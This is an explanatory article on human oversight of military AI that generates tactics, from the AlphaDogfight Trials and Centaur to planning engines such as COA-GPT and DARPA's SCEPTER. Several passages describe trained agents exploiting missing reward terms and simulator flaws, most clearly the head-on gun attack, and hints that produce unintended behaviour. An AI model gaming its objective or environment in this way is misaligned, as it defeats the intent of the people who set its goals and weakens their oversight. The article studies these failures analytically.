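# Human oversight of military AI systems that generate their own tactics

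## What tactic-generating systems are and where people can control them

Most military automation carries out tactics that people chose. A cruise missile follows a route that a planner drew, and a ship's automatic gun fires at incoming missiles under conditions that engineers wrote down. Even opponents in war games have tended to use conventional tactics. DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), a project notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes Army exercises in which the people playing the enemy rely on long-established tactics and procedures.

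People give a tactic-generating system a goal, a description of the situation and a set of permitted actions, and it works out how to use the forces. Nobody wrote the resulting manoeuvre or plan beforehand, and it may be one that nobody on the staff would have thought of.

### Two kinds of system

Some of these systems steer a vehicle using an agent, which is software that chooses actions by itself in response to what it senses. Aboard an aircraft, the agent repeatedly reads the sensors and picks a control action, deciding within fractions of a second. One example is Centaur, made by the European defence company Helsing. In May and June 2025 it flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea against another, crewed Gripen, in combat beyond visual range (fought with sensors and missiles at distances where the pilots cannot see each other). According to Helsing (2025), the agent had full control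 of the aircraft for combat manoeuvres once the pilot switched it on. Helsing trained it by self-play, in which an agent fights current and earlier copies of itself in simulation and learns from a score which actions worked. Helsing itself claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities". DARPA's *ACE*, a programme page from the Pentagon's research agency, describes combat at closer range in 2023 and 2024, when agents flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one. The programme's dogfights in 2020 had been simulated.

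A planning engine searches for courses of action and offers them to a human staff, who have anything from seconds to hours to decide, but it doesn't move any forces itself. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early one, built at the US Army Research Laboratory on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and tested in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the hostile force and seize an objective on the far side. A user typed in the mission, the terrain and a list of every unit on both sides. Within seconds the program returned several plans, each with a name, a purpose and a map. The user picked one and asked for changes in writing, and the program redrew it. The whole exchange took a few minutes, and the simulated battle began only after a person approved the final version. Each unit then followed its order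 until the fight ended or a new plan arrived.

In this modest trial, the game's built-in software played the enemy, mostly from fixed defensive positions, and the human corrections were the same two scripted instructions every time (the first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit). The experiment tested whether the program could take a correction, but not whether a commander under pressure would have known which correction to make. The US Air Force's later planning experiments came closer to examining that question.

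Newer engines cover more of the planning. Vincent (2026), in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*, reports that a Texas start-up will prototype an engine named Omega with US Special Operations Command under an agreement worth up to $7.5 million. Andy Markoff, the company's chief executive, says that commanders can use it to generate a single plan containing objectives, the tactics to achieve them and the tasks under those tactics, and can repair the plan "in seconds" as the fight changes. He is describing the speed without giving a measurement. Even if the software repairs a plan in seconds, the plan still has to wait for staff to read it, unless they stop reading closely.

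### Tactics, doctrine and rules

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines tactics as "the employment and ordered arrangement of forces in relation to each other". So a tactic is a way of using forces in a particular engagement, from one turn by one aircraft to a large coordinated attack. A course of action is a proposed plan for a military problem. It states which forces do what, where and when, and usually contains several tactics.

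Doctrine is the body of methods that a force has agreed on, written down and trained its people to use. It lets units that have never met coordinate, because they mean the same thing by "envelopment" or "area defence". It also makes a force predictable to its own side, so a pilot who loses sight of a wingman has a fair idea of where the wingman went. Written methods preserve what earlier crews learned, sometimes through loss of life, including things that a simulator may leave out. The Department of Defense describes joint doctrine as official advice, so a commander with a good reason may set it aside.

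Rules of engagement leave less room for judgement than doctrine does. They are directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue combat. Training rules, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, are meant to prevent deaths in practice combat. The two are easy to confuse when reading about a trial. An agent that keeps its distance in a mock dogfight has obeyed a training rule, which is no evidence about whether it would hold fire when the rules of engagement require it. A manoeuvre can also depart from doctrine without breaking either kind of rule, and an attack that follows doctrine can still be disastrous if it is aimed at the wrong target.

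### Where people can exert control

People can shape what a tactic-generating system does at seven points, from first stating the goal to reviewing the fight afterward. Each point involves quite different things for the two kinds of system.

| Point of control | With a manoeuvring agent | With a planning engine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Engineers write the score that training rewards | The commander and staff state the problem and the mission |
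| Testing | Simulated fights, then flights with a pilot aboard who can take over | Experts grade the plans, or a simulation plays them out |
| Fixing limits | Software bounds on height, distance or area | Prohibitions and requirements that every plan must respect |
| Approving deployment | An official clears the agent for an aircraft and a type of mission | An official clears the engine for use by a staff |
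| Choosing among options | Hardly possible for single manoeuvres | The commander picks, amends or rejects a plan |
| Intervening during action | A pilot or remote supervisor stops the agent or redirects it | The commander sends the units new orders |
| Reviewing afterwards | Engineers study the recorded flight and retrain the agent | The staff compares the plan with what happened |

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, review "meaningful human control", a phrase that came out of the debate over autonomous weapons and still has no agreed definition. They say people must be able to understand a system and intervene in it, and responsibility for what it does must be traceable to a person. They want people to set the goals and keep the final say over grave decisions. They would also match the degree of control to the risk, so that in the most dangerous uses software only supports a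 human who decides. A planning engine can meet that standard, but a manoeuvring agent cannot if every turn in a fight counts as a grave decision, because nobody can approve a choice that lasts a fraction of a second. People therefore have to control an agent mostly before the flight, by setting its objective and limits and by testing it.

The objective deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In the StarCraft trial, Goecks and Waytowich scored each battle by adding ten points for every unit that advanced over a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and subtracting ten for every unit that retreated over a bridge or was lost. Withdrawing a unit over a bridge therefore lowered the score as much as losing it. That may be harmless when the score is only used to compare plans, but an agent trained on it would have little reason to save a unit by withdrawing it. A reviewer would find no single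 line of the agent's software showing that anyone had decided this.

Setting the objective is a formal stage of military planning, which American joint doctrine calls mission analysis. Before anyone proposes a course of action, the staff works out the tasks, limits, facts, assumptions, risks and what the commander still needs to know, then restates the mission in one sentence. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this stage alone. It gave twenty models the documents for ten invented crises and graded their briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts had written, using doctrine as the standard. The best model met 62% of them. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document and 33% of those that required inference. About six in ten failures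 were omissions, which are hard for a reader to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. The benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, so it cannot show whether people do better.

In one of its scenarios, an American force is protecting Cuban civilians under orders that also call for regime-change plans, which may go ahead only after a separate political decision. The experts required a brief to keep the two missions separate, because an engine that merged them could produce effective tactics for a war nobody had authorised. This matters for Omega because, if it works as Markoff describes, it generates the objectives along with the tactics, so the first point of control becomes another output for the staff to check.

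The Department of Defense distinguishes two kinds of limits that a higher command can set: a constraint, which requires an action, and a restraint, which prohibits one. These limits matter more when communications fail. Markoff says that copies of Omega's models can run at scattered sites, each within bounds that higher headquarters has set, and keep planning locally when the link drops. During that time headquarters cannot choose or intervene, so its only remaining control is the bounds it set earlier, though people at the local site may still have plenty of control.

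Choosing among options is often the strongest point of human control over a planning engine. American planners already have tests for judging those options. A plan is adequate if it can accomplish the mission and follows the planning guidance, and acceptable if it is proportional, worth the resources and losses involved, lawful and politically supportable. But the engine generates the options, so a commander who picks the best of four plans has not considered a fifth that the software never produced. The written corrections in the StarCraft trial are valuable partly because they let a person ask for a plan the software did not offer.

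Approval and review belong together because these systems change. Markoff says that his company checks new data before any model learns from it, and that it can quickly retrain a single model and send out a vetted update. This process keeps the models from learning during combat and gives people a chance to inspect each update. But an official who approved the engine under the standard of human judgment set by law and policy may be responsible for different software months later.

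### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms describe a person's role while a system is running. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the action goes ahead if the person does nothing.

Both terms describe human control over a particular action, so both can apply to the same machine. In the Gripen flights, Centaur manoeuvred without the pilot's approval, but Helsing says that a safety pilot, meaning a pilot aboard a test aircraft who can switch off the agent and take the controls, could take back control at any time. The human was therefore on the loop for manoeuvring. Saab (2025) says that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", so the pilot was in the loop for firing, although TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* adds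 that the weapons were simulated.

Saying that an aircraft "has a human in the loop" means little without specifying which action the human controls. Control over flying and control over firing also overlap. Even when a pilot approves every shot, the software agent's flying determines which shots are available, at what range, and how much danger the aircraft faces if the pilot hesitates.

### The central difficulty

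A tactic is valuable partly because the opponent does not expect it, and a supervisor may not expect it either. DARPA's *DISCORD* outlines a programme that invited proposals in May 2026. The programme is to build a "tactics engine" that offers commanders a range of different strategies, so that adversaries cannot accurately predict what those commanders will do.

A pilot or staff officer notices trouble by comparing what is happening with what they expect, and much of that expectation comes from doctrine. If an agent breaks off an attack in a way that no pilot was taught, it may have found a good tactic, misread a sensor, or be pursuing points that a badly designed scoring rule awards. These can look the same from the cockpit, and a supervisor who intervenes whenever something looks odd will cancel the unusual manoeuvres that make the agent useful.

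A tactic can surprise the enemy without surprising the side that uses it, as in an ambush, which the people who laid it agreed on beforehand. A planning engine leaves room for this because staff can read an odd plan, question it and warn neighbouring units before anyone moves. DISCORD's outline seems to rely on this, since the commander picks from the portfolio and part of the unpredictability comes from that choice. This is a research programme's aim and has not yet been shown to work. When an agent chooses tactics during a fight, staff have no time to review them first. Its supervisor can learn its habits from testing, but only in situations that the tests included.

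A second programme, DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence* (DICE), makes both demands of the same software. It is confined to simulation and seeks groups of agents whose abilities emerge from their interaction, but which also stay on mission and "maintain doctrine". The Debrief's *DARPA wants to build an army of 100000 AI agents* describes the unpredictability of emergent behaviour as both the programme's appeal and its danger. The two demands conflict because an enemy who has studied the doctrine can anticipate whatever follows it. How much they conflict probably depends on the part of doctrine. Holding agents to agreed altitudes helps friendly aircraft a great deal and reveals fairly little to the enemy, whereas holding them to a standard form of attack reveals much more.

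## How agents trained against themselves find new tactics

The self-play that produced Centaur is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that scored higher.

### Learning from a score

Training runs in a simulator, one small step at a time. The agent receives the state, a list of numbers describing the situation, such as the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. It chooses an action, such as a setting for the stick and throttle. The simulator advances the flight by a fraction of a second, then returns a new state and a reward, a number the designers have set to be higher for better outcomes. The learned policy, the rule that turns states into actions, is usually a neural network. The training software keeps adjusting the network's internal numbers so that choices that earn high rewards become more likely.

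A turn can look good now and prove ruinous ten seconds later, so the software does not maximise the next reward alone. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, the sum runs over the steps of a fight, and E means the average over everything that can vary by chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin trained with γ = 0.99. The agent moved its controls 50 times per simulated second, so a reward one second away counted for 0.99^50, or about 61%, of its full value, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%. Training of this kind does little to encourage a policy to set up an attack that succeeds half a minute later.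 Lockheed added a second layer that made decisions only ten times a second, so with the same γ, a reward could be five times as far away and still carry the same weight.

The agent also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, because otherwise it would settle on the first thing that worked. Lockheed's training method gave the agent a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied. New tactics come from this exploration, because an agent that starts without any doctrine can try whatever the simulator permits and keeps what scores well.

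### Fighting earlier versions

An agent that trains against one fixed opponent learns to beat that opponent and perhaps little else. Self-play supplies better opponents as the agent improves. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the Coliseum, a self-play training arena built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). The newest agent fights opponents drawn from a store of earlier agents that no longer learn. Skilled opponents come up more often than weak ones, but the mix stays varied so that the agent doesn't specialise against a single style. The software periodically calculates the newest agent's win rate. Once that rate reaches a set level, the software adds a copy of the agent to the store and training continues on the next version.

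To rank the agents by skill, the Coliseum uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In the logistic form of the system, an agent with rating R_A should score against an agent with rating R_B, on average,

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An agent that wins a share p of its fights leads its opponent by 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points. For an 80% win rate, p/(1 − p) is 4 and its logarithm is about 0.602, so the gap is about 241 points. DeMay and colleagues describe Elo's older version, which uses a bell curve and gives nearly the same answer.

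This kind of rating compares an agent only with others in the pool, so it can keep rising even if every agent in the pool has the same weakness. It also reduces skill to one number, which hides how an agent's performance varies by opponent. Two of Lockheed's policies each won an average of 22 fights in 100 against the company's most defensive agents, but against its most aggressive agents one won 28 and the other 19.

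The Coliseum combines self-play with a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and approaches the real fight in stages. When the agent reaches the required win ratio, it moves on to a slightly harder task. Lockheed's agent faced a similar progression of opponents. It first fought simple scripted aircraft, and after winning more than half of those fights it also fought earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival companies' agents. There were thirty opponents in addition to self-play, and the software scheduled more fights against the ones that were hard to beat. Each manoeuvring policy took up to a month to train.

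### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA tested these methods publicly in 2020 in its AlphaDogfight Trials. Before its ACE programme moved on to real aircraft, the agency wanted to find out whether agents could learn to dogfight at all. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots. The eight teams had less than a year to prepare and ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm. They were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

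APL ran the contest in a simulator built on JSBSim, an open-source model of flight physics. Each fight matched two F-16s armed only with guns and lasted at most 300 seconds. An aircraft lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet. Each agent received the exact position, velocity, attitude and health of both aircraft.

In the simulator, an aircraft damaged its opponent for as long as the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the attacker's nose. The simulator did not model bullets. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet, and there was no damage closer than 500 feet.

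The teams flew against APL's own agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and against one another in a practice round in May. Early agents kept flying into the ground, but by January, after about four months of work, the leading ones flew something like the basic manoeuvres taught to fighter pilots. The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020, online because of the pandemic. The teams faced APL's agents again on the first day and fought each other on the second. Four teams advanced to the last day, when Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2 and Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2.

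Heron, a Maryland company with about 30 employees, then beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4. If each kill counts as a win, that is an 80% win rate and a gap of 241 Elo points. With only 20 fights, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from roughly 58% to 92%, or 60 to 420 Elo points, if the fights were independent. Heron's record across the event is better evidence that its agent was the strongest. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills against other agents and 16 losses.

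In the last match, Heron's agent fought an Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the service's weapons instructor course. He wore a virtual-reality headset that showed him where his opponent was and flashed red when he was being hit. Heron won 5–0. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander, writing in The War Zone, counted 15 valid gun shots for the agent and none for the pilot. Banger lost the first four fights quickly. In the fifth he gave up on standard manoeuvres, pulled away in hard turns at up to nine times the force of gravity and took the fight down towards the ground, but this only delayed his loss. Lockheed's agent, the runner-up, also beat a weapons-school graduate 5–0, so the human's defeat did not depend on a trick unique to Heron's agent.

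DARPA officials disagreed publicly about what the result meant. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, opened the final by saying that the tools were ready for weapons system designers to use. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat.

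### The head-on gun attack

Heron's agent won most of its fights by turning straight at its opponent, firing as the two aircraft closed nose to nose, and swerving away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

American training rules normally keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun attacks from in front, because two aircraft pointing at each other can easily collide. In combat, a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may also fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. The Navy commander estimated that a pilot attempting a head-on shot has about three seconds to track the target, judge the shot, fire and avoid a crash. He considered it a low-probability shot for a human. Since pilots never train for it, most would not think of trying it.

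The scoring rule made the attack worth trying. At a steady closing speed, the nearer half of the gun's range accounts for three quarters of the damage available in a straight pass, so an aircraft that turns away early gives up most of the score. Lockheed's agent tended to stop attacking at about 800 feet. By the same calculation, that gave up 23% of the available damage, and Pope and colleagues report that most of its defeats by Heron ended with Heron's aircraft nearly out of health. The scoring rule also explains the near misses. If two aircraft close at 1,000 feet per second, a modest combined speed of 590 knots, an agent that holds its aim down to 500 feet has half a second to avoid a collision.

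In Lockheed's training, the head-on attack came from one change to the reward. A policy called Control Zone lost about a point for every step its aircraft spent in front of the opponent, wherever the aircraft's nose was pointing, and it learned to get behind. For two "shooter" policies, the engineers replaced that term with one that depended only on how well the nose was pointed at the opponent. Without anyone suggesting it, those policies learned to attack from every side, including head on.

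Heron's agent also took risks. Ben Bell, a senior engineer at the company, told Sandboxx News in *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that it gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and to limiting its own risk. If it estimated a 51% chance of a kill on the way into a neutral pass, it would take it. That is the right choice if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and avoiding the pass 0, because 0.51 − 0.49 is greater than zero. If losing the aircraft counts twice as much as destroying the enemy's, the attack is worthwhile only when the chance of winning exceeds two thirds, and if it counts four times as much, only above 80%. An air force might accept even odds for a cheap drone and refuse them for a crewed fighter. A commander ought to decide how much a loss counts, but in training an engineer sets it as a coefficient. Bell said that Heron could make the agent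 more careful.

### Three explanations of a surprising tactic

When an agent does something that no pilot would do, it may have found a sound tactic that people overlooked, its reward may lack a rule that people take for granted, or it may be exploiting a flaw in the simulator, in which case the tactic will fail in a real aircraft. An observer cannot tell which of these has happened by watching the manoeuvre, and more than one can be true at once. The two faults need different repairs, because improving the reward does not fix the simulator.

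A missing rule explains much of the head-on attack. Pope and colleagues write that a fight ended when time ran out or when gunfire or flying too low reduced an aircraft's health to zero. They mention no penalty for a collision. Debris did no harm, and the 500-foot training rule did not apply. Lockheed penalized its Control Zone policy for getting too close only when it was behind the opponent, to discourage overshooting. Attacks that a pilot would consider reckless were therefore a sensible way for the agents to score well. A collision penalty would be easy to add, or a separate program could enforce a minimum distance regardless of what the agent had learned.

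Good evidence also suggests that the agents exploited the simulator. In the contest, pointing the nose at the target counted as hitting it. A real gunner has to allow for the bullets' time of flight, so the Navy commander lists plane of motion, range and lead among the things a pilot must solve continuously. Perfect information made aiming even easier. The cone in which a target counted as hit reached only one degree to either side of the nose, which is about 52 feet at the gun's maximum range and 9 feet at its minimum. An agent that misjudged its target's direction by one degree would have lost the shot, and radars and cameras make errors. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the contest, call perfect state information an unrealistic feature of the top agents' wins over human pilots.

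Javorsek told reporters, according to The Next Web, that some behaviour in the fights was peculiar and that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. No published account identifies such an artifact. Lockheed's engineers did find that the same network, given the same inputs on two kinds of graphics processor, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Over repeated calculations, 50 times a second, the differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss, and the engineers had to cut off the trailing decimals to make the agent behave consistently. This shows how closely a trained agent can depend on the machine it runs on, though it isn't an exploit.

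The case that the agent made a real discovery is still stronger than sceptics allowed at the time. Training rules keep pilots from rehearsing the head-on shot, but an enemy doesn't have to follow those rules. This leaves a gap in the pilots' tactics that an agent with fast, steady aim is well placed to exploit. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons-school graduate who commentated on the final, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but warned about its perfect information, Aviation Today reported. The Navy commander was confident that software with the same data his cockpit gives him could take a valid missile shot faster than he could, so its advantage in speed would not depend on having better information.

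Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, accepted the win but made a different objection. She wrote that dogfighting is so rule-bound that whoever can fly longest at the aircraft's limits will win, and she asked to hear about it when an AI could reliably tell combatants from civilians. She was right that the trials didn't test this. Her argument also implies that the agents had a real advantage in flying. Part of that advantage would carry over to a real aircraft, where Banger's nine-g turns would have exhausted him within a minute or so without affecting the software.

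The head-on attack probably depended on a missing rule and a forgiving gun model, as well as the agent's real superiority in aiming. Researchers could have separated these causes by retraining the agent with a collision penalty, then with errors in the opponent's reported position, then with bullets that take time to arrive, and checking when the attack disappeared. Neither DeMay's team nor Pope's reports having done this, though Pope and colleagues name imperfect information as a next step. Later flights in real aircraft tested other parts of the problem.

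### What hints do to the search

If a rule missing from the reward causes harm, the obvious remedy is to put more human knowledge into the reward. Engineers already do this because an untrained agent that moves its controls at random almost never gets an opponent inside a two-degree cone, so it almost never earns a point and has little to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for things that experts consider progress, such as approaching the opponent from behind.

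Lockheed relied heavily on reward shaping, which adds hints about good tactics to an agent's reward. Fighter pilots helped design the reward for Control Zone, a manoeuvring policy named after the region behind an aircraft's tail where, according to Navy training material, the defender cannot shake off the attacker. A former pilot watched recordings of the results, and the engineers revised the rewards until the behaviour looked right. The hints seem to have helped. When Lockheed limited the top layer's reward to gunfire given and taken, that version won 91 more fights than it lost over 300 test fights. Two versions that used the same manoeuvring policies but kept the hints won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The starting positions in training also differed, so the hints may not explain the whole gap.

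DeMay and colleagues preferred a well-designed curriculum to shaping. Shaping tends to reward behaviour that nobody intended, and it keeps the agent from finding the best policy because the developer has already specified part of the solution. Control Zone illustrates the second problem. An agent that loses points whenever it is in front of its opponent has been steered away from the head-on attack before training begins. This benefits an air force that wants predictable wingmen, but it is a serious omission for one that wants to know what an enemy's agent might do.

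Changes that make training easier can have unintended effects. Lockheed trained its shooter policies in fights where both aircraft had ten times the normal health, because fights otherwise ended too soon to provide much experience of gunfire. Its engineers suspect that this is why the agent broke off at 800 feet against Heron. It had learned to position itself for the next exchange, but fights in the real contest often ended before another exchange could happen. The agent also did not receive the opponent's health as an input, so it could not detect when one more second of firing would win.

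Pope and colleagues present the resulting caution as a strength and suggest that their agent could make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most. They may be right, but nobody chose that caution on its merits.

In the clearest experiment on a failed hint, the Swiss group of Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues trained simulated aircraft to escape from opponents (*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The basic reward consisted only of penalties: two points for being shot down or for shooting a friend, and five for leaving the map. The researchers then added a seemingly sensible hint, giving agents a tenth of a point for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from an opponent and deducting the same amount for every step within 6 kilometres. Agents trained with the hint survived for less time than those trained on the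 penalties alone. Agents that were also rewarded for speed did even worse, because fast aircraft kept leaving the map.

Twenty steps at a safe distance earn two points, which cancels the penalty for being shot down, and a training fight could last 300 steps. The agent could therefore be shot down and still finish with a positive total. One form of hint avoids this problem. If Φ is a score for how promising a state is, engineers can add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step, which rewards improvement and penalizes losing ground. If Φ is set to zero at the end of the fight, the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does. The terms can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. For the same reason, they cannot supply a rule that the original reward lacks, such as a collision penalty, which is useful only if it changes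 the best policy.

### From single aircraft to teams

Fights between groups have many more possibilities because each aircraft's actions can be combined with those of every other aircraft. Researchers commonly handle this by splitting the decision into layers, as Lockheed did when it trained a top-level policy to pick among three manoeuvring policies. Selmonaj and colleagues extend the idea to teams. Their lower layer has one policy for fighting and one for escaping, and a "commander" policy selects which one each aircraft uses and which nearby opponent it attacks. They trained the fighting policy in five levels, starting against stationary targets and ending against a mixture of its own earlier versions.

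Over 1,000 simulated fights of three against three, the best commander's team won 63.7%, lost 16.2% and drew the rest. The opponents flew with the same kinds of trained policies but received random orders, about three-quarters of which were to fight. The result therefore measures how much better learned orders are than random ones, not how the team would do against a competent human commander. All the aircraft also flew at the same altitude with perfect information. In this setting, more information led to worse orders. A commander that could see and choose among three opponents per aircraft won 48.2% of its fights, less than the one that saw only two.

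The head-on attack also appeared here, but it accounted for most of the fighting policy's remaining losses in one set of tests. These losses came when two aircraft faced each other and fired at the same moment, with equal chances of destroying each other. In this simulator, a target inside the gun's cone is destroyed with a fixed probability of 70% or 85%, depending on the type of aircraft, and the cone is several times wider than the one in DARPA's contest, so finer aim gains much less. The two simulators differ in many other ways, but the contrast supports the view that the gun model helped make Heron's tactic so strong.

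In team fights, the reward also reflects a judgement about friendly fire. The basic reward already penalised an agent for shooting down a friend. When the researchers penalised the victim as well, the agents became more cautious, so friendly kills fell slightly and draws rose. They kept the basic reward, reasoning that accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance. That is a reasonable engineering choice in a simulation, but in an operational system it would mean deciding how many of one's own people to endanger for a higher win rate.

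A later system simulates fights in three dimensions with larger teams. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained F-16 agents on the same flight model that DARPA's contest used, with separate policies for attacking, gaining a position behind the enemy and defending. Agents with a trained commander won 80% of ten-on-ten fights, in which their opponents again chose among their policies at random. The group has connected the agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, so that people in a mock cockpit can fight alongside or against them. The group hopes the agents' unfamiliar manoeuvres will help train pilots, but it has not yet published results from fights involving people.

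When a system is split into layers, a reviewer can read the orders that the upper layer gives. Selmonaj and colleagues reported, for example, that their best commander ordered attacks 87% of the time and escapes 13%. No one could extract those figures from a single network that moves the controls directly. A record of the orders shows that an aircraft was told to attack a particular opponent, but not whether it will go in from behind or head on, because the lower layer makes that choice.

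## Designing systems to depart from doctrine

Lockheed's agents learned the head-on attack without anyone asking for it. DARPA has since paid companies to build planning engines that deliberately search for unfamiliar plans, because an enemy who has studied a force's doctrine can prepare for the tactics in it.

### The cost of being predictable

An opponent can learn a large force's doctrine without spies, because the force teaches it to thousands of officers, practises it in exercises that outsiders can watch, and then fights by it. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, to work out how much this predictability harms the force.

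Suppose an attacker has a doctrinal plan and an unusual one, and the defender has time to prepare for only one. The table gives the attacker's chance of success, with numbers invented for the example.

| Attacker's plan | Defender has prepared for the doctrinal plan | Defender has prepared for the unusual plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Unusual | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An attacker who always follows doctrine succeeds 30% of the time once the defender notices. Never following doctrine lowers that to 20%, because the defender then prepares for the unusual plan.

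Now suppose the attacker chooses at random, using the doctrinal plan with probability p. Against a defender who has prepared for that plan, the chance of success is

0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

and against a defender who has prepared for the unusual plan it is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

A defender who knows p will choose whichever preparation gives the attacker the lower chance of success. Raising p lowers one of these chances and raises the other, so the attacker's guaranteed chance is highest where they are equal. Setting 0.7 − 0.4p equal to 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5, where both chances are 0.5. An attacker who mixes the plans evenly therefore succeeds half the time, whatever the defender does. The defender does best by preparing for the doctrinal plan 60% of the time, which limits either plan to a 0.5 chance of success. Neither side can guarantee itself a better result, so game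 theorists call 0.5 the value of the game.

Against a defender who prepares by tossing a coin, the unusual plan in this example succeeds 45% of the time and the doctrinal plan 55%. A staff that graded the two plans separately would choose doctrine every time, and would succeed only 30% of the time because the defender would prepare for it. The unusual plan is useful because it forces the defender to divide preparations between the two.

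If a supervisor vetoes every unusual plan, the side's guaranteed chance of success also returns to 0.3, however well the engine mixes its proposals, because only doctrinal plans are used. If the supervisor replaces a share v of the unusual plans with doctrinal ones, the guaranteed chance is 0.5 − 0.2v, so vetoing half of them lowers it to 0.4. The loss takes time to appear, because doctrinal plans still succeed half the time as long as the defender keeps dividing the preparations 60–40.

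This model leaves out the reason for having a supervisor, which is that some unusual plans are bad and vetoing them helps. The model also requires the attacker to choose between plans at random. An attacker who alternates between the plans succeeds only 25% of the time against a defender who spots the pattern, which is worse than always following doctrine.

The US Marine Corps plans to let people play against software that generates its own tactics. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that an online war game with drone swarms and carrier strike groups will run from December 2026 to April 2027. The company Strategy Robot built the opponent, which uses computational game theory to generate and adapt courses of action. If the same players face it repeatedly, their results could show whether people learn to predict it.

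### SCEPTER

The word "engine" in DARPA's Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER) comes from chess engines, the programs that play chess and help people analyse their games. Aaron Kofford, who managed SCEPTER, explained this to Breaking Defense in 2023 for *3 ways DARPA aims to tame 'strategic chaos' with AI*. He also called SCEPTER "a pretty crazy idea" and said his team was still asking whether it could work at all.

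There are too many ways to fight a battle for any computer to try them all. If each of 20 units has five options at each of ten moments, there are about 10^140 combinations, before counting what the enemy does. People therefore have to decide how to simplify the problem, and their decisions determine which unexpected tactics the software can find.

DARPA's *SCEPTER* sets out a search in which agents with goals but no script first explore a simplified model of the fighting, looking for "novel and surprising" courses of action. The best few then go through detailed simulators that the military already trusts, and people review them. DARPA gives the search speed as 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 agents in a scenario. Even at the slower speed, the software could play 10,000 versions of a one-day battle in a day, one after another. DARPA acknowledges that people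 can check only a few plans, so it is also paying for software that measures the plans' quality, and those measurements determine which ones people read.

DARPA hired three organisations, and each simplifies the problem differently.

Charles River Analytics, a research firm in Massachusetts, combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, in which software works through explicit rules and categories, as tax software does. Michael Harradon, who leads the work, compares it to a driver at a junction considering left, right and straight ahead, but not every angle in between. People supply some of these rules of thumb and the learning algorithm works out others. This leaves people to decide what counts as an option. Software limited to left, right and straight ahead will never propose driving across a field, and officers who base the options on their training may unintentionally reintroduce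 doctrine.

Parallax Advanced Research, a non-profit, asks people to draw causal networks, which are flowcharts of events and what could follow each one. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. People also mark which situations are good or bad, and software runs through the chart repeatedly to find the paths with the best outcomes. The software doesn't need to understand what the events mean. Its plans are new routes through the chart, so they can surprise the person who drew it only in how they combine events already considered possible. They are easier to check because a reviewer can follow each plan from event to event.

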